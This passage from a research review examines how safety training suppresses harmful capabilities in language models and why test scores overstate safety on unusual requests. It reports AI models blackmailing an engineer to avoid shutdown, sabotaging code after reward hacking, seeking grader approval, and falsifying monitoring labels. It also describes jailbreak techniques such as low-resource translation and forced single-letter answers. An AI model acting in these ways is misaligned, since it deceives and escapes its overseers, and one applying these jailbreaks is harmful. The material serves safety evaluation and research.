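Even so, the earlier training still affects how a model responds to further training. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the scores were back near their starting point, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models changed in the third. This was true for safety, misbehaviour and a neutral test with positive and negative film reviews. Two models with the same score on a safety test can therefore differ greatly in how much training it would take to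 make them harmful.

Guo and colleagues' damaged models also recovered quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, training on ten examples of refusal brought harmful answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. They take this as a sign that the internal representations needed for safety had survived. That is plausible, but a base model might also learn to refuse from very few examples. Comparing the two would show how much of the speed comes from the earlier safety training.

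### Training on reasoning and on rewards

Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals in another way. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models after training on mathematics or programming problems. When these models received harmful requests, their chain of thought often identified the harm but then gave a reason to help. For example, the response to a request for a plan to steal customers' card details might include the assumption that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the prompt did not say so. A small amount of safety reasoning in the training data largely prevented this.

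These models kept the knowledge and still recognized harm, but they made a different decision after recognizing it. Reasoning gives a model many more chances to reach a compliant answer, and training on mathematics rewards it for finding some way to solve every problem. The second point is a conjecture, but it would explain why examples of reasoning about safety helped.

Later reinforcement learning can teach new misbehaviour as well as weaken old restraints. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to advice that would harm them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured how much more harmful the models became towards these users than towards others.

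Safety training protected models in the only setting where it was tested directly. Acting as therapists, two base models with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit vulnerable users, while chat models of the same size mostly did not. This is because reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model itself produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones. Training on recorded harmful responses would bypass this protection.

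In other settings, models with stronger initial abilities did worse. Larger chat models learned less harmful behaviour as therapists (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when they gave general advice (0.81) or discussed politics (0.72). Telling the advice model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models seem to be better both at following a cue to be careful and at identifying users who want approval.

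The paper's title says that whether safety training reduces or worsens later misbehaviour depends on the environment, which goes further than this evidence. The reversal concerns model size and ability, and the researchers compared base and chat models only in the therapist setting. Safety training might make later misbehaviour worse in the other two settings, for example by teaching models to please users, but that comparison is still missing.

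### Knowledge, production and disposition

The three meanings of suppression apply differently to the information stored in a model, the model's ability to use that information to produce harmful text, and its tendency to do so when prompted.

The evidence strongly suggests that training does not erase harmful knowledge. Harmful answers return after researchers delete weights, train the model on a hundred harmless examples or make a few neurons easier to activate, and none of these changes could supply missing facts. The main uncertainty is whether specialised knowledge survives. Standard tests mix many kinds of harm and score answers on whether they are compliant and specific, not whether the instructions would work. A model could therefore lose some rare technical detail without any of these experiments detecting it.

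Training appears both to block harmful text and to reorganise the weights that produce it. Removing refusal brings harmful text back, so the model can still produce it and something normally stops it. But after preference training, some of the weights involved are much easier to separate from the rest of the network than they were in the base model. Orgad and colleagues also found that models which had lost much of the ability to produce harmful text could still explain why a request was harmful, though somewhat less well. On a five-point scale, the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the smaller Qwen model. Producing harmful text and understanding harm therefore depend on partly different weights.

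A more direct test of reorganisation would be to find the weights a base model relies on to produce harmful responses and delete those same weights from its aligned version. If the aligned model still produced harmful responses, the capability would have moved to other weights. If harmful responses collapsed, the capability would have stayed in the same weights while the model's other abilities came to depend on them less.

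Safety training changes a model's disposition most, and later training reverses that change most easily. "Blocked" is the closest description of the harmful capability, but it suggests a fixed barrier, whereas the tendency to refuse shifts with almost any further training and carries traces of earlier stages. A model's disposition also depends on more than its ability to write harmful answers. Narrow training on bad medical or financial advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues reduced it by first deleting a small set of weights chosen for that purpose, but deleting the weights behind harmful responses helped only occasionally. A model that has become worse at carrying out harmful requests can therefore still learn to give harmful answers to people who never asked for them.

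## Why good test results lead to overconfidence about unusual requests

Safety training leaves much of a model's harmful capability in place, so the model is safe only if its refusal mechanism responds to every harmful request. Developers check this mainly by sending the model a set of harmful requests and reporting the rate of harmful answers. A low rate is good evidence of safety on requests like those in the test, but much weaker evidence of safety on edge cases, which are requests unlike any in training or testing.

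### Different mechanisms can pass the same test

Any test covers a small sample of the requests a model could receive. Several internal mechanisms could produce a perfect score on that sample, and some of them would respond differently to requests outside it. We therefore can't predict from the score alone how the model will handle those other requests. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories with different predictions about unobserved cases.

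Imagine two chat models. The keyword model refuses any request that contains an alarming word, such as "bomb" or "poison". The consequence model predicts what would probably happen if it answered, and refuses if someone would get hurt. A developer tests both on 500 bluntly worded harmful requests and 500 ordinary harmless ones, like those in the top two rows of the table, and both get a perfect score.

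| Request | Keyword model | Consequence model |
|---|---|---|
| How do I make a bomb? | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I bake bread? | Answers | Answers |
| How do I keep my dog away from rat poison? | Refuses | Answers |
| My ex-wife moved to get away from me. Work out her new address from these photos. | Answers | Refuses |

The keyword model's mistake about rat poison is an inconvenience, but its mistake about the address could get someone killed, and the developer would have no warning of either.

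Bayes' rule shows how little the test helps to tell the two apart. Let *K* be the hypothesis that a model works by keywords and *C* the hypothesis that it works by consequences. After the model passes,

$$\frac{P(K\mid \text{pass})}{P(C\mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid K)}{P(\text{pass}\mid C)}\times\frac{P(K)}{P(C)}$$

Both kinds of model are certain to pass, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who thought the keyword explanation was 70% likely before the test should still think it 70% likely afterwards, whether the test had a thousand prompts or a million. The test does rule out other possibilities, such as a model that never refuses.

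A single well-chosen prompt can provide more evidence. Suppose the keyword model would refuse a harmful request that contains no alarming words 10% of the time, and the consequence model would refuse it 95% of the time. One refusal would raise the probability of the consequence explanation from 30% to about 80%, and a second to about 97%. But the developer has to suspect that the model might be relying on keywords to write such a prompt. Many of the failures researchers have measured came from features of a request that hardly anyone had thought to vary.

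### What a perfect score implies about the failure rate

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts. If its true failure rate is *p* and the prompts are independent random draws, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a perfect score on *n* prompts would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

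If a test of 3,000 prompts finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower.

| Prompts with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures it allows in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
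| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The bound applies to 10 million requests only if they are the same kind as the test prompts. If every test prompt is harmful but only one real request in a thousand is, 10 million real requests include about 10,000 harmful ones, and a bound of one failure per thousand allows about ten failures among them. A developer can therefore make the same result sound alarming or reassuring by choosing whether to count all requests or only harmful ones.

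The bound also assumes independent prompts, but test sets often contain many variations on a few ideas. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, and the model's response depends only on the template, the test has only 30 independent samples and the bound rises to almost 10%. Testing each prompt once also doesn't show whether the model would respond the same way each time. *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that Ryan McBain, a psychologist who studies health policy, repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide, and that the model usually refused but occasionally answered.

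The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Let *t*(*x*) be the probability of request *x* in the test, *u*(*x*) its probability in real use, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the model fails on it. Then

$$\sum_x u(x)\,f(x) \;\le\; k\sum_x t(x)\,f(x), \qquad k=\max_x\frac{u(x)}{t(x)}$$

If no request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, *k* is at most 10 and the bound weakens from 0.1% to 1%. If people send a kind of request that the test could never have included, *k* is infinite and there is no bound.

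Suppose one real request in a hundred is of an unusual kind, and the model fails on 30% of these. It will then fail 30,000 times in 10 million requests, but a test that leaves out the unusual kind will find none of these failures. A random sample of 3,000 real requests would fix this, because it would include about 30 unusual requests and about nine failures. But if the unusual kind made up only one request in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 74% of the time, although the model would still fail about 300 times in 10 million requests.

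Even a random sample of requests represents future use only if people don't change what they ask in response to the model. People who want harmful answers look for wordings that work and share them, so a type of request may become more common because the model fails on it.

### Early explanations of these failures

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives competing objectives as one of two reasons why safety training fails on some requests (summarised in Shida, Imai and Kansa, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, 2026). Developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and a request that appeals strongly to helpfulness, for example by claiming an educational purpose, can outweigh the training to refuse. A test made up of blunt requests measures only how readily the model refuses when its helpfulness training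 gives it little reason to comply.

The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read and reason from a wide range of text, but safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. The model can therefore understand some requests that its safety training doesn't cover. Frank's coded requests, which the models mostly treated as puzzles to decode, look like an example.

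Both ideas have held up well, but neither describes a mechanism inside the network. After a failure, it is usually easy to say that helpfulness outweighed safety or that the training data were too narrow. Predicting which requests will cause failures is harder and requires knowing what the model's refusals depend on.

### When the answer must be a single letter

The format of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B received each question twice, once with four options and a request for a single letter, and once as an open question without the options.

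Llama refused about 10% of the time on open-ended questions, and Qwen about 1%. Both models almost never refused when they had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, even on those that Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended attempts. Llama chose the right option on those questions about as often as on the others.

The instruction to give only a letter seems to reduce refusals more than the options themselves do. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They used the probability that its first word would be "I" to estimate how close it was to refusing, because "I" began 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other responses. This probability was about 0.5 when the prompt gave the options and about 0.05 when it also asked for only a letter. Qwen behaved similarly.

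Part of this drop is trivial, because an instruction to write one letter makes every other first word less likely. Measurements inside Llama suggest that this doesn't explain the whole drop. For the open questions it usually refused, the activations in layer 11 had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions were asked as multiple choice, the similarity was under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The refusal signal was therefore already weak well before the model chose a word. The same comparison in Qwen was too noisy to add much evidence.

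Epifantsev and colleagues also argue that choosing a letter actively competes with refusing. When they ablated ten attention heads in Llama that promote answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers had no such effect. But probabilities must sum to one, so making the letters less likely makes other words more likely, whether or not a refusal process has restarted. The rise in "I" was also small and did not occur in Qwen.

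Answering these questions isn't necessarily a safety failure, since one letter gives a user far less information than a written explanation. But the experiment shows that a model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge is almost useless for predicting whether it would refuse to explain the same material. Models can still respond to harm in a multiple-choice format. In the earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a statement of harmful intent disrupted the model's answers to two-option questions even though the model never openly refused. Developers can't assume that one model's response to a format will hold for another.

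### The same request in another language

Safety also varies with language, at least in small open models. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 other languages and grouped all 18 by how much training data exists for them. It tested the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. With plain translation, Llama complied with about 8% of requests in the languages with the most data, such as English and French, and with over 70% in the two groups with the least. In the lowest group, Qwen complied with about 55% and Aya with about 35%. A developer who tested Llama only in major languages would have badly underestimated how often it complies.

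These figures probably overstate the practical danger. The researchers translated each response back into English and counted it as a success for the attacker unless an automatic judge classified it as a refusal. They filtered out responses that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply to a misunderstood request would still count. Google Translate may also have produced some poor translations.

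Their probes suggest that the failures have more than one cause. For each language, they trained a probe to tell the harmful requests from harmless ones with matching sentence structure. They scored it by how often it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.85 in all but the lowest group of languages. In some of these high-scoring languages the models usually complied, so the information needed to recognise harm was present but usually did not lead to refusal. In two of the languages with the least data, the probes fell close to 0.5 in the late layers, so the models may not have represented the harm there at all.

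Detecting harm and refusing are separate in other languages, as they are in English. Testing how well a model labels requests as harmful or harmless in each language would therefore not show whether it refuses the harmful ones.

### From conversation to action

The gap between chat and agents has had the most serious consequences so far. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running programs or sending emails. Developers first built safety training around conversations, so the 2023 explanations predict that it will be less reliable for agents.

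*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes a clear case. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks, where it learned to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the work, which is called reward hacking. The model then began to misbehave more broadly, including sabotaging code. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that RLHF had fixed the problem.

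Anthropic found a similar gap in its released models. In one test, a model acting as an agent in a fictional company could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. Kutasov and colleagues now think the main reason is that Claude 4's safety training didn't cover situations of this kind. Nearly all of it consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models to chat. The researchers also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and whether training for other abilities had caused it.

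On this account, a model in a situation that its safety training doesn't cover falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It treats the test scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story might. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the misbehavior.

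Anthropic also added descriptions of tools to its existing safety training and varied the developer's instructions in the prompts. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. Training in these altered settings still substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests. Because Anthropic made both changes together, we can't tell how much the tool descriptions contributed. But features of the prompt with no bearing on right and wrong seem to have partly determined whether the model's safety training took effect.

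### How widely safety training can generalise

Safety training may also work on requests unlike those it included. Kutasov and colleagues tried two ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4, which together are a real-world counterpart to the keyword and consequence models.

The more obvious approach was to train on scenarios like the test. The researchers generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided those means. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for avoiding them, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

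The alternative was to train on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice but never has to act. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenario data. But the model trained on advice did better in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios resembling a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training close to a test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

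The advice data worked only when the answers were very good. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, not much below the starting rate, so the choice of topic alone did not make the training generalise.

Other attempts may not work as well. The researchers tried many datasets and reported which worked best on their tests, and a method chosen this way tends to look better than it is, though the separate audit makes this less of a concern. The advice was also closer to the test than it might seem, because the users in those conversations were tempted to break rules or evade oversight, much as the AI was in the scenarios.

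*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that safety training can generalise. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. In its summary, Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

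*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also from Anthropic, describes models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

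These findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues show that training can generalise widely when the data are good enough, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. In both accounts, a developer can't tell from the training data or the main test score how far a particular model's good behaviour extends.

### Models that aim for a high score

The keyword model passes tests because its crude rule happens to work on them. A model could also pass because it has learned to work out what a grader wants and provide it. On tests that resemble training, such a reward-seeking model would behave just like one that avoids harm for other reasons. The two would behave differently when the input suggested that nobody was grading the response, or that the grader wanted something harmful.

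*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for reward-seeking in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken from a single reinforcement learning run. The researchers taught each snapshot that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later snapshots favoured the grader more. The run included no safety training, so we can't conclude that RLHF aimed at safety has the same effect. But reward-seeking can evidently grow during reinforcement learning, and ordinary tests would not reveal it.

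*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on a wider variety of tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward. This complicates the lesson of the agent experiments, in which more varied safety training helped. Variety makes it harder for a model to succeed with a rule that works only in chat. If the prediction is right, variety may also make pleasing the grader a more successful strategy, and both changes would raise test scores.

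### The case for relying on tests

In October 2026, the journalist Arthur Holland Michel argued in *MIT Technology Review* that people have too much faith that AI systems will refuse. According to Guillaud, Michel learned that researchers can't be sure they have found every part of a model that contributes to a refusal.

People often trust things that nobody fully understands, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still can't fully explain how they cause unconsciousness. Aspirin was sold for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Doctors trust these drugs because of trials and long experience. Engineers likewise rely on load tests and safety margins for materials whose failure they can't predict from first principles.

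Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of higher risk, so doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared the drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, patients taking two of them died at a higher rate than those taking the placebo. Similarly, the first account of how DPO reduces toxicity in language models came with a successful intervention, but it explains only a small part of the effect in larger models.

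Even interpretability specialists have scaled back their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to work whose progress it could measure. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. If developers had to wait for a full account of the mechanism before releasing a model, they might never release one, and they would learn nothing from how models behave in use.

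This is a good argument against demanding complete explanations, but it is less convincing as a defence of relying on test scores for unusual requests, because tests of drugs and bridges are more informative than tests of language models. The patients in a drug trial resemble those who will later take the drug, and the drug stays the same, whereas developers replace or retrain their models every few months. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20, but requests can't be ranked this way, and a model that refuses a blunt request may answer a politer version of it, as o3 did with the question about pyrotechnics. Some people also deliberately search for requests that make a model produce harmful outputs, whereas patients don't search for ways to make a drug poisonous.

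Behavioural evidence may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who monitor a model by reading its outputs and chain of thought will therefore see less of the reasoning behind its decisions.

### When behavioural evidence is enough

How much a developer can infer from tests depends on how the model will be used. If a shop's customer service assistant sometimes gives rude replies, for example, the developer can test it on a random sample of real conversations and take new samples as customers' questions change. A failure rate of 0.1% would be tolerable, staff can apologise for the mistakes, and few people have much to gain from provoking a rude reply, so the developer can rely on these tests without knowing which neurons are involved.

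A 0.1% bound on the failure rate is too weak when a single failure could be catastrophic, as with help making a biological weapon. The people most likely to cause such a catastrophe will also choose their requests carefully, so a random sample of past conversations is a poor guide to what they will send. More tests help only if they include requests on which a fragile mechanism would fail, and the developer can't be sure they have thought of them all.

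Knowing whether refusal depends on the language of a request, where the assistant's turn begins, or the presence of tools would help a developer a great deal, even without a complete account of the network. A partial explanation like this can suggest new prompts to test. If the model doesn't respond to them as predicted, the developer learns that the explanation was wrong.

An agent with access to a company's servers is a harder case, because it can encounter situations that no test covered and act before anyone checks. The developer can restrict what the agent can do or require a person to approve its riskier actions. These safeguards would still work even if the model behaved well only in situations like those tested.

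## Testing outputs for the failures that remain

Even a well-trained model produces harmful text for some requests, or occasionally for a request it usually refuses. Developers look for these failures by sending the model harmful requests, sampling its responses, grading them and reporting the share that are harmful. Each step involves choices, some of which can move the reported rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero without any change in the model.

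### Choosing and varying the requests

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed early test sets and found that many contained flawed requests. A language model wrote the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, and 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. Another set includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. A third includes a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. Counting that answer as a failure makes a model look worse than it is.

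Souly and colleagues assembled 313 better requests in six categories of harm that all the major developers prohibit. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so graders can check the responses, and publishing those responses reveals little. But because the test covers only information that is easy to find, it can't show whether a model would share rare expertise, where its help would matter most. The set is also too small to measure low failure rates. A model that passed all 313 requests could still fail on about 1% of such requests, by the bound in the previous section.

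Testers usually also vary each request, such as by rewording it, translating it or framing it as fiction, since a model may refuse one version and answer another. Souly and colleagues ran 37 published jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B and scored the responses from 0 (harmless) to 1. Most jailbreaks scored low on average, but an attacker who tried all 37 on each request and kept the best response would have averaged at least 0.95 against every model. These models are now old, but any test that averages over attempts will understate what a persistent attacker can get.

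### Grading the responses

The crudest grader searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every response without one as harmful, even when the model complies but gives a useless answer. One paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic bypassed GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most of the responses were vacuous or incoherent.

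Their own grader is a language model that decides whether a response is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, as does a response that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing. Ratings of 4 and 3 become 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of about 0.63.

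To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had five people rate 1,361 responses and compared the graders' scores with the median human rating. They also measured how closely each grader's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Grader | Average error on the 0–1 scale | Agreement with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
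| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching outputs for phrases overstated harm by almost half the scoring scale and tended to rank the wrong jailbreaks as most effective. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks which overcome refusal also make a model's answers worse. To rule out the effect of refusal, they tested this on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models also tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when the researchers applied the same jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions.

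The choice of grader can reverse a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests. For requests translated into languages with little training data, the measured success rate was 96.0% with a phrase search, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read Vicuna's selected responses and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

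The very high compliance rates Ifebi and colleagues reported for such languages may be inflated in the same way, because their filters would probably not have removed a fluent translation of the request.

No grader in the comparison was always stricter than the others. For requests framed as fiction, the trained classifier found no harmful responses, while the Qwen3 grader counted 37.3% as successes. Only human labels could show which was more accurate, and Souly and colleagues had validated StrongREJECT's instructions with a different model. Even a well-validated grader of this kind judges whether instructions are convincing, which doesn't establish that they work.

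### Harmless requests that a model refuses

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so developers also measure over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) is a small set of hand-written prompts that tests for it. The set includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), it pairs these with unsafe prompts to test whether a model responds to intent or to keywords. The keyword model in the previous section's example would fail this test.

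Hand-written sets are small, and developers can train on them once they are public. OR-Bench, a 2024 successor, contains about 80,000 prompts generated by language models. Automatic generation covers far more topics but makes it harder to be sure that every prompt is harmless. Graders may also mistake harmless prompts for unsafe ones. According to *CourtGuard*, disagreements about XSTest mostly concern safe but sensitive prompts, such as questions about someone's private information.

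The text of a request does not always determine the right response. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a test made up of chemistry questions for which the same answer could support legitimate research or an attack. Scale AI, a data company, built the test with a centre at NIST, the US standards agency. Counting refusals is a poor way to measure safety on such questions, because the best response may be a partial answer of the kind that OpenAI's newer training rewards.

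### An average can hide a bad request

Suppose two models each respond harmfully to 0.05% of harmful requests. In the first model, every request has the same 0.05% chance of getting a harmful response. In the second, one request in 1,000 gets a harmful response half the time, and the rest never do. If a developer sends each model 3,000 random harmful requests once each, both will give 1.5 harmful responses on average, so the developer can't tell the models apart with this test.

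An attacker needs about 2,000 attempts on average to get a harmful response from the first model. With the second model, a bad request works after two attempts on average, and whoever finds it can share it.

A tester can distinguish the models by repeating the requests that produce harmful responses. If the tester sends 30,000 different requests once each, about 15 should fail. Sending each of those 15 another 100 times will produce almost no further harmful responses from the first model and about 50 per request from the second. Sending only 300 requests 100 times each would also take 30,000 responses but work less well, because there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 would be among those that trigger the second model's failures.

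Real models do fail when a tester repeats a request. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the same 50 requests without any jailbreak, using the default sampling settings of a popular program for running models. None of their three graders found a failure when the model gave one response per request. When it gave 100, the Qwen3 grader found at least one harmful response for half of the requests. If every request were equally likely to fail, a failure rate of 0.7% per response would produce this result.

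Some of those failures may be grading errors, since the chance of at least one error grows with the number of responses graded. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 100 will flag at least one in a batch of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time. The search for phrases flagged at least one response to every request, and some of the flagged responses were incoherent or unrelated text. Still, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the next time.

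### Forecasting the worst request

A developer may test thousands of requests before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how likely the worst request in a larger set is to produce a harmful behaviour. They first estimate each test request's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. In the example above, the highest elicitation probability is 0.0005 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, although both models have the same average.

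They then convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, under which the score of the worst request among *n* rises in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

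On this line, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is one half, so the exponent of *p* goes from −8 to −4, −2, −1 and −0.5.

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly see no failures, yet among 100,000 requests, one is forecast to fail a tenth of the time. This forecast is sensitive to the measurements used to make it. If the worst request among the first 1,000 had a failure probability of 0.00001 instead, the forecast for 100,000 would fall from 0.1 to about 0.01.

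Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most experiments, they defined the harmful behaviour as producing one specific sentence, because they could calculate its probability without sampling.

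When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time, and it did so 72% of the time across all combinations of test size and deployment size. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside that range must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, where even a large ratio makes little practical difference. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ten.

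A smaller experiment was closer to an ordinary safety test. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 requests and tried to predict whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They were right in 75% of cases. However, they counted a response as useful if it contained a certain keyword, which a useless response can also contain.

The main assumption is that dangerous requests lie at the end of a smooth trend. In the second model of the earlier example, nearly every request has an elicitation probability of zero, so the ten highest scores in a small test would probably give no warning. The same would be true of a backdoored model like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Jones and colleagues also assume that users send the same kinds of requests as those in the test and don't adapt to the model. They checked forecasts over at most three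 orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand requests to a billion spans six.

The further a forecast extrapolates, the more it depends on which curve is fitted to the data. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimated the cost of mistakes in 25,400 sessions with coding agents, and found that 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total. When they extended the two best-fitting curves to 10,000 times as many sessions, one put the typical cost of the worst session at about $10,000 and the other at about $760,000. If a few severe incidents cause most of the harm, total harm can rise even as a model's average rate of misbehaviour falls.

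### Probabilities too small to sample

Some failures would matter even if their probability were one in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to measure probabilities this small in tiny transformers with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs, such as English words or Python code, and estimated how often the model's top prediction was a particular token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually never produce the chosen token.

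One approach was importance sampling. It draws inputs *x* from a new distribution *q* that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for having done so:

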